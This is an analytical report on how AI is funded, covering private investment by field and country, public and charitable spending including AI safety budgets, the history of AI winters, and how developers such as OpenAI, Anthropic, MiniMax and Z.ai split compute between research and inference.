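Counting deals instead of dollars gives a different ranking. Robotics had the largest share of AI deals in 2025, at 11.4%, according to CB Insights' *the state of ai report* (2026). CB Insights' *ai in professional services* (2026) reported that by August 2026 "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines, led the market by number of deals. Part of the difference arises because CB Insights counts defence companies such as Anduril and self-driving companies such as Applied Intuition as robotics. But even together, robotics, self-driving cars, defence and drones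 took only 6.5% of the money in Stanford HAI's data. Investors are funding many ideas for such machines, mostly with small sums.

The United States received $285.9 billion in private AI investment, or 83% of the world total, and companies in California alone received $218 billion. China received $12.4 billion, not counting state funds. Even without the $86.3 billion that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised, the United States would have had about 16 times as much as China. The figures for smaller countries are much less certain. Stanford HAI estimates investment in Britain at $5.9 billion, while the OECD estimates it at $13.8 billion, about half of which came from three deals.

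Money for applications may be spread more evenly across regions than money for models. European startups with industry-specific AI received 67% as much funding as their American counterparts in the first half of 2026, up from 9% in 2018, according to an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey. The estimate is cited in Rzeczpospolita's *Spadek o jedną trzecią rok do roku* (2026) by Dominik Laskowski, who has an interest in the trend because he co-founded and runs a Polish automation company of this kind. Over the same half-year, North America's share of all venture capital for AI rose to 86%, from about 79% in 2025, because of the huge rounds for model developers.

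Those rounds made investment even more concentrated in 2026. AI companies raised $495.5 billion between January and September, 2.8 times as much as a year earlier, in 21% fewer deals, according to Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), which uses CB Insights data. OpenAI and Anthropic took 46% of it, but all other AI companies still raised $268.5 billion, about 1.5 times what the whole industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had raised in the same months of 2025.

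The table below gives examples of the year's large deals. The sources are Kommersant, KPMG (2026) for the first quarter, and ot.gr's *Venture Capitals* (2026), which reports KPMG's figures for the third quarter. The table excludes Anthropic's share sale in November because a public offering is not private investment.

| Field | Money raised, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| General models | OpenAI $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion, each over several rounds; xAI $20 billion; Safe Superintelligence $5 billion; Moonshot AI and Mistral $3.5 billion each |
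| Data software | Databricks $5 billion |
| Data centres | Nscale $4.4 billion over two rounds; Crusoe $3.9 billion |
| Robots | Neura Robotics $1.8 billion |
| Defence | Helsing $1.8 billion |
| Self-driving cars | Wayve $1.5 billion |

Investment in defence AI may be growing faster than the table suggests. Venture funds put a record $37.9 billion into defence technology in the third quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *Venture investment in defense technology reached $37.9 billion* (2026). That is seven times Stanford HAI's figure for AI in defence in all of 2025, but it covers every kind of defence technology. How much of it counts as AI depends on how one classifies products such as self-steering drones.

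### One model, many uses

A small share of the money doesn't have to mean slow progress in a field, because many fields can use the same general model. Suppose a specialised AI system costs $500 million to build for each field. A general model costs $10 billion once, plus $100 million to adapt it to each field. For ten fields, the specialised systems cost $5 billion and the general route costs $11 billion. For forty fields, the specialised systems cost $20 billion and the general route only $14 billion. If G is the cost of the general model, s the cost of a specialised system and a the cost of adaptation, the general route is cheaper once the number of fields is above

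G / (s − a)

which is 25 in this example. Later improvements widen the gap. A better general model can help all forty fields, while a better system for reading X-rays helps only radiology.

Coding tools show how spending on one AI model can benefit several products. Anthropic sells Claude Code, a tool that uses its Claude models to write and change software. Cursor, a competing product from Anysphere, also ran on Anthropic's models in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025). Anthropic's spending on better models therefore improved both its own product and its competitor's, and could also benefit people using the same models in law or marketing.

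General models can also create work for specialised companies. In the third quarter of 2026, more than a third of American cybersecurity seed deals (startups' earliest funding rounds) went to AI security startups. Most of these startups were building products to protect AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026). Few customers would have needed such products before companies began using agents.

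The argument has a limit, which is that the example above assumes a model can do the whole job once someone has adapted it. In many fields it can do only part of the job. If a project takes T years, and AI makes a share f of that time go m times faster, the project now takes

T × (1 − f + f / m)

The time can't fall below T × (1 − f), however large m becomes. How much general models help therefore depends heavily on what is in the part they don't affect, which differs between drugs, cars and robots.

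### Drug discovery

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with four years of laboratory work followed by eight years of human trials and approval. If AI makes the laboratory work four times faster, the total falls to nine years, and even instant laboratory work would only cut it to eight.

General models can read the scientific literature, write analysis code and suggest which proteins a drug might act on. Specialised investment pays for what reading can't replace, such as chemists, laboratory robots, experiments whose results nobody has published and, above all, clinical trials. AI may find suitable patients faster or cut the paperwork, but doctors who need to know whether patients live longer over three years still have to wait three years.

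Choosing better drug candidates before trials could matter more than speed. Roughly nine in ten candidates that enter human trials never reach the market. If each candidate costs $100 million to test and one in ten succeeds, the trials cost $1 billion per approved drug. If an AI system raised the success rate to one in five, the cost would fall to $500 million. But an investor who funds such a system today has to wait years for trial results to find out whether the candidates were better.

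### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best test of what investment in a single application can achieve without much help from general models, because most of the $147.4 billion that the OECD counts for transport was invested before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The money paid for cars, sensors, detailed maps, safety drivers and engineers. Companies have put driverless taxis on the streets of some American and Chinese cities, but they have not achieved the general replacement of human drivers that many investors had hoped for.

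General models can help a car interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. But the car has to react within a fraction of a second, using the chips it carries, and the company has to show that it is safe. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that its true death rate is below 3/n per mile. To show with that confidence that it is safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death.

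A thousand cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need five years for this. Five thousand cars would need one year, so more money can shorten the wait, unlike in a drug trial. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them comes sooner. Simulated driving also helps, though a company still needs real miles to check that the simulation is accurate. After a major change to the software, miles driven on the old version may no longer count, which is a difficulty for a company that hopes to benefit from a better general model every few months.

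### Robots

A robot has to understand what someone wants, recognise the objects in front of it and then move them. General models already help with the first two tasks. Physical Intelligence, an American startup, built its first robot model on a Google model trained on images and text. The company raised $600 million in November 2025 at a valuation of $5.6 billion, according to Stanford HAI.

Movement is harder to learn from existing data. People have already written the text that language models learn from, but nobody has made a comparable record of how hard to grip an egg or what a stuck drawer feels like. Robot companies have to produce much of this data themselves, often by having people steer robots through a task repeatedly. If a robot and its operator cost $60 an hour, $600 million would buy ten million hours of demonstrations, with nothing left for engineers or chips. Some of the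 data may become less useful when the company redesigns the robot's hands.

Robots also have to be manufactured. A software company can serve another million customers with the same program, though it needs more computing power. A million robots at $20,000 each cost $20 billion, more than twice what investors put into robotics companies in 2025. Motors wear out, and a robot that drops one plate in a hundred is not much use in a restaurant, even if it understands every order.

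Doubling investment in general models would not remove the need to pay for trials, test miles and machines in all three fields. Where one of these is the main constraint on a field, a dollar of specialised investment probably produces more progress than a dollar spent on a better general model.

### Where the revenue and the users are

Coding has almost none of these physical obstacles. The product is text, a computer can test much of it within seconds, and a customer can start using it the same day. Annualised revenue from Claude Code was above $200 million by July 2025, about two months after its wide release, according to The Decoder. It had passed $1 billion by December, according to a company announcement reported in vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code* (2025). Cursor's annualised revenue rose tenfold to $500 million between November 2024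 and June 2025.

None of Stanford HAI's 25 focus areas is for coding, so the table can't show how much investors put into an application with some of the clearest revenue. The $2.3 billion that Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, raised in November 2025 has to be counted under another area, such as AI agents, or left out. Adding up revenue from coding would also count some dollars twice, because Cursor passed part of what its customers paid on to Anthropic.

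Anthropic's accounts don't show how much of its revenue comes from coding either. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that, of nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, about $3.8 billion came from customers who paid by usage and $789 million from subscriptions. This split doesn't isolate coding, because software companies and law firms can both pay by usage, and Claude Code is available under both arrangements. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put business customers at roughly 80% of revenue, but that figure doesn't show how much of their spending was on coding.

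In McKinsey's 2025 survey, which Stanford HAI reports, 58% of respondents in the technology sector said their organisations used AI in software engineering. Only 24% said their organisations had expanded agents beyond trials in that function, and in most business functions fewer than one in ten respondents said so.

In consumer goods and retail, 51% of respondents reported using AI for marketing and sales, but companies specialising in AI for marketing and digital advertising raised only $2.5 billion, or 0.7% of all private investment. This fits the case for general models, since a marketing department that can write its adverts with an ordinary chatbot has less reason to buy from a specialist. Low investment in a field is therefore poor evidence that few people in it use AI.

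Developers have another reason to favour coding, because they can use coding tools to build their next models. According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, this use is the core of the company's business plan. General models may therefore improve faster at coding than at work that matters less to their developers, even when both kinds of work need only text.

It is less clear whether coding can keep paying for general models. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by about 150% in the second quarter of 2026, to $11.6 billion, but by only about 45% in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is nearing saturation. To explain the slowdown, thezvi gives more weight to stronger competing models and users' dislike of several Claude releases. If customers moved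 to a rival, coding still brings in the money, but for a different developer. Saturation would be more serious for investors, because developers would need to earn more from other applications, and much of the income from medicine, transport and robotics would have to wait for trials, road tests and factories.

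## What governments and charitable funders pay for

Private investors want a return on their AI investments, usually within a few years. Governments and charities can pay for work that may never bring in revenue, such as basic research, military systems and studies of how AI could cause harm. They spend much less than private investors. The United States government spent about $20.5 billion on AI between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI, which is about 7% of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025 alone.

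### American federal spending

Grants made up $15.9 billion of the $20.5 billion, contracts $3.9 billion and "other transaction agreements" $0.65 billion. A grant pays for work that the recipient proposes, usually university research. Under a contract, the government buys something for its own use. Other transaction agreements are well suited to prototypes because they let agencies skip many ordinary purchasing rules. The median grant was $304,000, enough for a small research team but far too little to train a large model.

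Stanford HAI used public records of obligations, the amounts an agency has legally committed to pay. It counted an award only from the point where AI work first appeared in it. If an agency signed a software contract in 2018 and added AI work in 2021, Stanford HAI left out the money from the first three years and counted everything after that, including any part that paid for other work.

The method misses classified contracts, because agencies don't publish them. This mostly affects the military and the intelligence agencies, so their real share is probably higher than the records suggest. The method also misses the salaries of the government's own researchers, and AI inside larger purchases whose descriptions don't mention it.

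In 2024 the American government awarded $5.05 billion in AI grants and $0.81 billion in contracts and other agreements. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health, provided 42% of the grant money, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) provided 38%. The Department of Defense accounted for 74% of the contracts and other agreements. In total, the health department spent about $2.1 billion, the NSF $1.9 billion and Defense $0.7 billion. On this count, the government spent much more on funding science than on buying for the military.

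More recent contract records show far more military money. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) found 1,743 contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the description. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, which could be worth up to $91.8 billion. Defense accounted for 98.9% of that maximum.

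Some of the increase may come from changes in wording. For October 2016 to January 2022, the same kind of search found only $261 million of commitments, while Stanford HAI counts about $2 billion of AI contracts up to the end of 2021. If officials now write "AI" where they once wrote "image analysis", the search finds more contracts even when the work hasn't changed. The $91.8 billion is also a maximum, of which agencies had committed less than 8%.

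Even the $7.2 billion, spread over two and a half years, is less than Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. This limits the government's power as a customer. Earlier that year, Anthropic refused to let its tools be used for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The defence secretary then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which, according to Denford and colleagues, effectively ended its federal work. Its sales to other customers kept growing.

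### Europe and China

The best-known totals for Europe and China measure different things from the American one.

| Place | Amount | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $20.5 billion | 2013–24 | Commitments under grants, contracts and other agreements |
| Europe | $3.7 billion | 2013–24 | Awarded value of contracts, without grants |
| China | $184 billion | 2000–23 | Investments in AI firms by government guidance funds |

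The European total leaves out grants because Stanford HAI could not collect them consistently. Grants make up more than three quarters of the American total, so it is fairer to compare Europe's $3.7 billion with the $3.9 billion of American contracts. Even then, the European figure may overstate spending, because European records often give the maximum value of a framework agreement, which lets agencies buy from a supplier for several years but doesn't oblige them to. Britain accounted for $1.6 billion of the European total, Germany for $505 million and France for $320 million. The European Commission has separately aimed to put about €1 billion a year into AI through its research and digital programmes, much of it as grants.

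The Chinese figure comes from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024). A national or local agency sets up a guidance fund with budget money, brings in state-owned companies and banks as partners, and buys shares in firms. Often it buys into another fund, which may invest in yet another. Beraja and colleagues traced the investments through up to four layers of ownership and found that only about 20% of those in AI firms were direct.

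The researchers identified AI firms by searching business registrations for terms such as "big data", "automation" and "robotics". This gave 1.4 million firms, of which 9,623 had received money from government funds. A maker of factory equipment could be counted as an AI firm even if AI was a small part of its business.

The state can also sell shares, unlike grants. If a fund invests $10 million and later sells its stake for $12 million, the government makes $2 million, but it does not get back a $10 million grant, whatever the research achieves. But the $184 billion leaves out research grants and government purchases of AI. Beraja and colleagues put the purchases at $5.6 billion a year and cite an estimate of up to $10 billion for AI research in 2018.

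It is harder to tell whether the guidance funds sped up Chinese AI. Of the firms that received both government and private money, 71% got the government money first. Private funds picked firms that had already produced about three times as much software as those the government chose. The government-backed firms then grew faster, by around 500% by the end of 2023, but they started from a lower base, so they did not necessarily add more products.

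Officials may have been good at spotting promising local firms. Private investors may also have followed the officials' choices because state backing suggested that a firm would get contracts and permits. Beraja and colleagues can't separate these explanations, and they say it still isn't clear that the results justify the cost.

### Budgets and announcements

In the United States, the president requests a budget, Congress appropriates money, and agencies commit it and then pay it out, sometimes years later. The amounts can change a lot between these stages. For the 2026 financial year, the White House asked for about $3.9 billion for the NSF, less than half of its previous budget, but Congress appropriated about $8.75 billion. Only part of the NSF's budget is for AI, but the agency is one of the two main sources of federal AI grants, so the difference matters to university researchers.

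President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI, and put the Department of Energy in charge. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project but does not itself fund it, so any large new budget has to come from Congress.

Britain's 2025 spending review set aside about £2 billion over several years for the government's AI plan. This is firmer than most headline figures because the review sets departments' budgets. The European Union's InvestAI plan, announced in February 2025, has a target of €200 billion, but the Commission expected €150 billion of it to come from companies and private investors.

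In March 2025, China announced a $138 billion state venture fund, which Stanford HAI lists among the year's main AI investments. The government hopes to raise that sum over 20 years, partly from private sources, and to spend it on several technologies. Even if it reaches the target, the fund would average about $7 billion a year, only part of which would go to AI.

Gulf governments invest largely through state-owned funds and companies, so little of their AI spending appears in an ordinary budget. Stanford HAI's timeline includes a $5 billion infrastructure deal between Amazon's cloud business and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. When a state-backed fund such as Abu Dhabi's MGX buys shares in an American developer, databases may record the deal as private investment in the United States, so totals for private investment may include some public money.

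### Public supercomputers

Governments also pay for computing power that researchers can use without renting it at commercial prices. By 2025 China had 85 AI supercomputers with full or partial public ownership, according to Stanford HAI. Europe and Central Asia had 44, up from three in 2018, and North America had 41. The Middle East and North Africa had three, despite large announcements by Gulf states.

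These counts are a poor measure of capacity, because a small machine counts as much as a large one. JUPITER, the German machine that became Europe's fastest supercomputer in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips roughly comparable to the H100. That is about 1.4% of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI. Scientists in many fields also have to share JUPITER.

Public machines therefore can't do much to speed up the training of the largest models. They are more useful for experiments that need hundreds of chips, which universities can rarely afford. Governments that want more capacity increasingly rely on companies. OpenAI has extended its Stargate project through partnerships in countries including the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Norway, and Nvidia works with national telecoms companies. A data centre built through such a partnership may be located in the country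 and described as national while a foreign company controls much of its technology.

### Paying for safety research

Safety research is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by testing them for dangerous abilities or finding ways to make them follow people's intentions. Capabilities research is work to make them better at tasks. Nobody publishes a full account of spending on either, but rough estimates are possible.

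The largest charitable funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to AI safety, security and building up the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which covers Coefficient Giving and ten other funders, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice because funders sometimes give to each other.

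The totals are lower under a narrower definition. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) uses a figure of $220 million for "strict" AI safety in 2025. Coefficient Giving's portfolio is broader and includes $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which mainly measures AI progress. Commitments also run ahead of spending because grants like this one are spread over several years.

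Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest government programmes dedicated to AI safety, has a budget of about £66 million a year, or close to $90 million.

Company spending on safety is the most uncertain part. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people, and each costs $1 million to $3 million a year including computing power, companies spend $0.3 billion to $0.9 billion a year.

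| Source of money | Rough estimate for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Charitable funders | $0.22 billion to $0.55 billion |
| Governments | $0.1 billion |
| AI companies | $0.3 billion to $0.9 billion |
| Total | $0.6 billion to $1.6 billion |

OpenAI and Anthropic together had costs of about $47 billion in 2025. If half of that went to research on better systems, the two companies spent 15 to 38 times as much on capabilities as everyone combined spent on safety. Including Google, Meta and Chinese developers would widen the gap. Charitable giving is growing fast, but so is spending on capabilities. Anthropic's research compute for the first half of 2026 cost more than three times what the bulletin's funders expected to give in the whole year.

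The comparison depends on what counts as safety spending. Safe Superintelligence, a company that wants to build a highly capable system and keep it safe, has reportedly raised $8 billion (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). If that counted as safety money, it would be far larger than every other source. Some methods also serve both safety and product development. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI systems follow people's wishes, and it then helped turn language models into popular products.

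Publications are another measure of the companies' effort. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* finds that safety's share of Anthropic's published research has fallen steadily, but suggests that this may simply be because Anthropic's product teams are publishing more. Safety's share of publications can fall even while spending on safety rises.

More money may not quickly produce much more safety research. A recruitment post from Coefficient Giving's AI team, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, argues that too few people are available to find and check projects. According to the post, a new grantmaker is expected to move more than $30 million in the first year, and the money will often sit unused if nobody takes the job. A commenter who has made grants for another fund objected that he could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million each. The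 reply was that some of them wanted other donors, while others were waiting for a review or had plans that fell below Coefficient Giving's standard. The wait for reviews supports the claim that staff are scarce, but also suggests that simpler reviews would help.

In the base case of PierreChuzeville's model, $6.84 billion a year becomes available for strict safety work in 2028, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of it well. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $0.92 billion in 2026. This doesn't refute the model, because Coefficient Giving defines safety work more broadly and some of its grants last several years, but the field may be able to grow faster than the model assumes.

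Much of the future money for AI safety depends on the success of the companies that safety researchers worry about. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. They haven't promised it all to AI safety. If the share price fell by 80%, the pledge would be worth about $22 billion. In Chen (2026), *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, one participant cites a 10% chance of such a fall among leading developers within two years and thinks the real chance may be higher. Another suggests safety money would matter less after a crash, but that is true only if the crash also slows dangerous research. If it doesn't, government funding would be a useful backup.

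### What public money did for neural networks

Research on neural networks, the basis of today's AI models, depended on public money long before anyone could make money from them. In the late 1950s the US Office of Naval Research paid for Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early network that learned from examples. The same office and a private charity, the System Development Foundation, helped to fund the 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams that made backpropagation widely known. This method calculates how much each connection in a network contributed to an error, so that all the connections can be adjusted.

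Interest in neural networks later faded again. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which relies on government grants and donations, began supporting a small group of researchers led by Hinton. In 2012 he and two students at the University of Toronto used two gaming chips to train a network that beat all its rivals at recognising objects in photographs. Google bought their three-person company within months.

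Companies made essential contributions too. Bell Labs developed networks that could read handwritten digits, and in 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Unlike companies, public and charitable funders kept paying for the work during long periods when it had no obvious commercial use.

Small grants to many researchers suit this kind of research. Stanford HAI counted 22,364 federal AI grants, which cost $15.9 billion in total. If just one of them led to benefits of $100 billion, it would cover that cost about six times over. A company that paid for the same grants would probably lose money, because innovators usually keep little of the benefits. The neural network story makes the odds look better than they were, though, because governments also backed many approaches that failed.

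Universities usually publish their findings, which lets others build on them. Industry now produces more than 90% of notable AI models and increasingly withholds details such as the training code, according to Stanford HAI. Public funding can no longer match company spending on the largest models, but it can still pay for open research and independent testing.

### The AI winters

Funding for AI has fallen sharply twice, in periods researchers call AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council and found that it had achieved far less than its researchers had promised. The council cut its support, and serious work continued at only a few British universities. In the United States, Congress had told the Defense Department to concentrate on research with a clear military use, and DARPA, the department's research agency, also cut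 back on open-ended AI projects.

Progress had stalled in the areas Lighthill criticised before those areas lost funding. He stressed the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem gets longer. If a program has ten choices at each step, a ten-step plan has 10 billion versions. A computer a thousand times faster can plan only three steps further. Larger budgets for the same methods would not have solved this.

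Funders also cut some work that had met its goals. DARPA's speech recognition programme ended in 1976 without a successor, although a system from Carnegie Mellon University had met the programme's main target of understanding speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. IBM kept working on speech with its own money, and its statistical methods later became standard. Britain also lost researchers, including Hinton, who had done his doctorate in Edinburgh but moved to California in the late 1970s after struggling to find funding at home. The cuts probably slowed British research more than they slowed the field as a whole.

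Funding returned in the 1980s, partly because of rivalry between countries. Japan announced a national programme to develop a new generation of computers, and Britain and the United States responded with their own. Companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from interviews with specialists. The rules were expensive to maintain, and by 1987 ordinary workstations could replace the costly machines built to run AI software. Sales collapsed, and DARPA again cut its AI budget after disappointing results.

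The loss of funding for one approach to AI during this second winter didn't stop progress on another, neural networks. Bell Labs built its digit reader in 1989, and in 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a network design that later became important for speech recognition and translation.

The strongest evidence that lost funding slowed progress comes from the slow adoption of backpropagation. Paul Werbos described how to use it for neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but few people were working on them by then, and the method became popular only in 1986. More funding might have shortened the delay. But the method might also have achieved little on the computers of 1974, so the delay can't be blamed on funding alone.

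Computers kept getting cheaper through both AI winters because businesses and households bought them for other reasons. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in twenty. In 2012, Hinton's group could train its network on chips that video game players had paid to develop. Today AI customers pay for much of the development of advanced chips, so a collapse in AI funding could slow progress in hardware as well as research. A new winter may therefore do more damage than the earlier ones did.

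## How AI developers divide their own budgets

In another AI winter, developers would probably cut research more than the computing that serves customers, because chips that serve paying customers bring in money at once. Research also takes up more of the computing budget than serving customers does at the companies whose costs are known, and most of that research spending goes to experiments that customers never see.

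### OpenAI's computing bill in 2024

In the best-known breakdown, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference for customers. Only about 10% of the research and development compute, or $500 million, went on the final training runs that produced the models OpenAI released.

The estimate starts from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last months of the year. Journalists reported three items from them: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the research item over "multiple years" in its accounts, so the $1 billion was one year's share of a larger cost. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period and doubled the $1 billion to $2 billion, which brings the total to $6.8 billion.

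Stanford HAI's AI Index shows $5.8 billion for the same year, the sum of the three items without the doubling. The higher total is closer to what OpenAI actually used in 2024, but only if OpenAI was spreading the cost over two years. If it was spreading the cost over four years, the total would be $8.8 billion.

Most of the $500 million for final training runs is the estimated cost of one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For example, 70,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $400 million. The lowest values give a total of $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion, so the 10% figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

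For the other models, the estimate starts from the amount of computation:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip's utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that it reaches in practice. A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 25% performs 9 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour. If training GPT-4o took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within Epoch's range, it needed about 22 million chip-hours and cost about $44 million at $2 per chip-hour.

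OpenAI's audited accounts later leaked. Zitron reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, including staff, and $2.65 billion on cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of serving customers. The estimates of $5 billion and $1.8 billion for compute fit within those amounts, but the accounts don't confirm the exact split.

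### MiniMax and Z.ai

Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their research compute costs when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those costs with the estimated cost of the models each company released. It includes models released up to three months after the spending period, because a company pays to train a model before releasing it.

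| Developer | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share depends on its Hailuo video models, one of which cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without them, the share falls to 12.2%. That figure is a little too low because the research total still includes Hailuo experiments, but it shows how much one model's uncertain training cost can change the result.

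These percentages are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the computation, because chips often sit idle during experiments while researchers fix errors or wait for the next test. If final runs get 10% of the money and reach 40% utilisation, while everything else reaches 20%, final runs account for about 18% of the computation.

### Why experiments cost more than the final run

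Before a final training run, researchers test ideas on models of various sizes, generate artificial training data and train models that the company never releases. Suppose a final run costs $400 million and a team has 200 ideas for improving it. Testing each idea at 1% of full size costs $4 million, or $800 million for all 200. Testing the best 20 at 10% of full size costs another $800 million. The final run is then a fifth of the $2 billion total. If the company also spends $600 million on artificial data and $400 million on a model it doesn't release, the final run's share drops to 13%.

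Testing fewer ideas could save the team money, but it would raise the risk of a mistake in the final run, which can waste $400 million and several months. An idea that cuts the compute needed for a given result by 30% also saves $120 million on this run and more on later ones. Ideas that work in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers repeat promising tests at a larger size.

A follower can skip many of these tests by copying the leader's methods or training on its outputs. Even knowing that something is possible helps a company decide what to try. In the example, a follower that knew which five ideas had worked could test just those at a tenth of full size, for $200 million, and then pay for the final run. It would spend $600 million, two thirds of it on the final run, instead of $2 billion.

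Neither Chinese company's share is close to two thirds. MiniMax's, at 22.6%, is higher than OpenAI's, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai's share is about the same as OpenAI's. One of Z.ai's models often calls itself Claude, but Denain and Wu give this little weight because the model may have picked up the name from text on the web. They conclude that three companies are too few to settle whether followers need fewer experiments.

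The share spent on final runs is also an imperfect test. A follower might save money by copying and spend it on its own experiments, which would leave its share as low as the leader's. Total spending is more informative. Z.ai spent about one twenty-third as much as OpenAI on research compute, so it was clearly possible to develop language models on far less, though not to match the best ones of the time.

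### Anthropic and OpenAI since 2025

The Chinese filings also show the companies' staff and other costs. The table uses Epoch AI's breakdown, which relies on press reports for its Anthropic figures.

| Share of operating costs in 2025 | Research compute | Inference | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (January to June) | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |
| MiniMax (January to September) | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
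| Anthropic (full year) | 42% | 28% | 30% together with other costs | |

Press reports implied that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on everything else. Its prospectus later showed that it spent $7.3 billion on compute and about $5.3 billion on everything else. Compute was therefore about 58% of its costs that year, not the 70% that the reports implied. Similar estimates for companies that don't publish accounts may also be more accurate for compute than for other costs.

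Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, which draws on the amended prospectus. Over the first nine months, compute made up $18.8 billion, or 55%, of its $34.5 billion in operating costs, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year from $433 million in 2023, compared with threefold a year for OpenAI's.

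Serving paying customers took about 15% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. At the same share, it would have cost about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, leaving $7.4 billion for research, free users and the company's own use of Claude. The actual cost may have been higher, because Anthropic paid more for some of its capacity.

About $5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill was for short-term capacity, which the company says costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. If the premium was 50%, the same capacity would have cost about $3.3 billion under a long contract. Anthropic's spending that quarter therefore overstates how much its computing power grew.

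OpenAI's accounts for 2025 are less detailed. Research and development made up 56% of its $34 billion in costs, cost of revenue 22%, sales and marketing 17% and administration 5%. The figures come from Zitron, a critic of the company's finances, but the Financial Times verified the leaked documents, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026).

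The accounts also show that OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, $10.59 billion under research and development and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue. If all of that was for compute, research took 64% of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference. The payments to Microsoft leave out other suppliers and may include fees, so they don't rule out an even split. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If between half and 64% of that went to research, it would come to $25 billion to $32 billion.

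### What researchers cost

Developers pay staff partly in shares, which makes staff costs harder to interpret. *OpenAI's First Half Results* (Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg) reports that stock payments to employees were among OpenAI's largest expenses in the first half of 2025. These awards dilute other shareholders but use no cash, so staff make up a larger share of a developer's reported costs than of the money it raises from investors.

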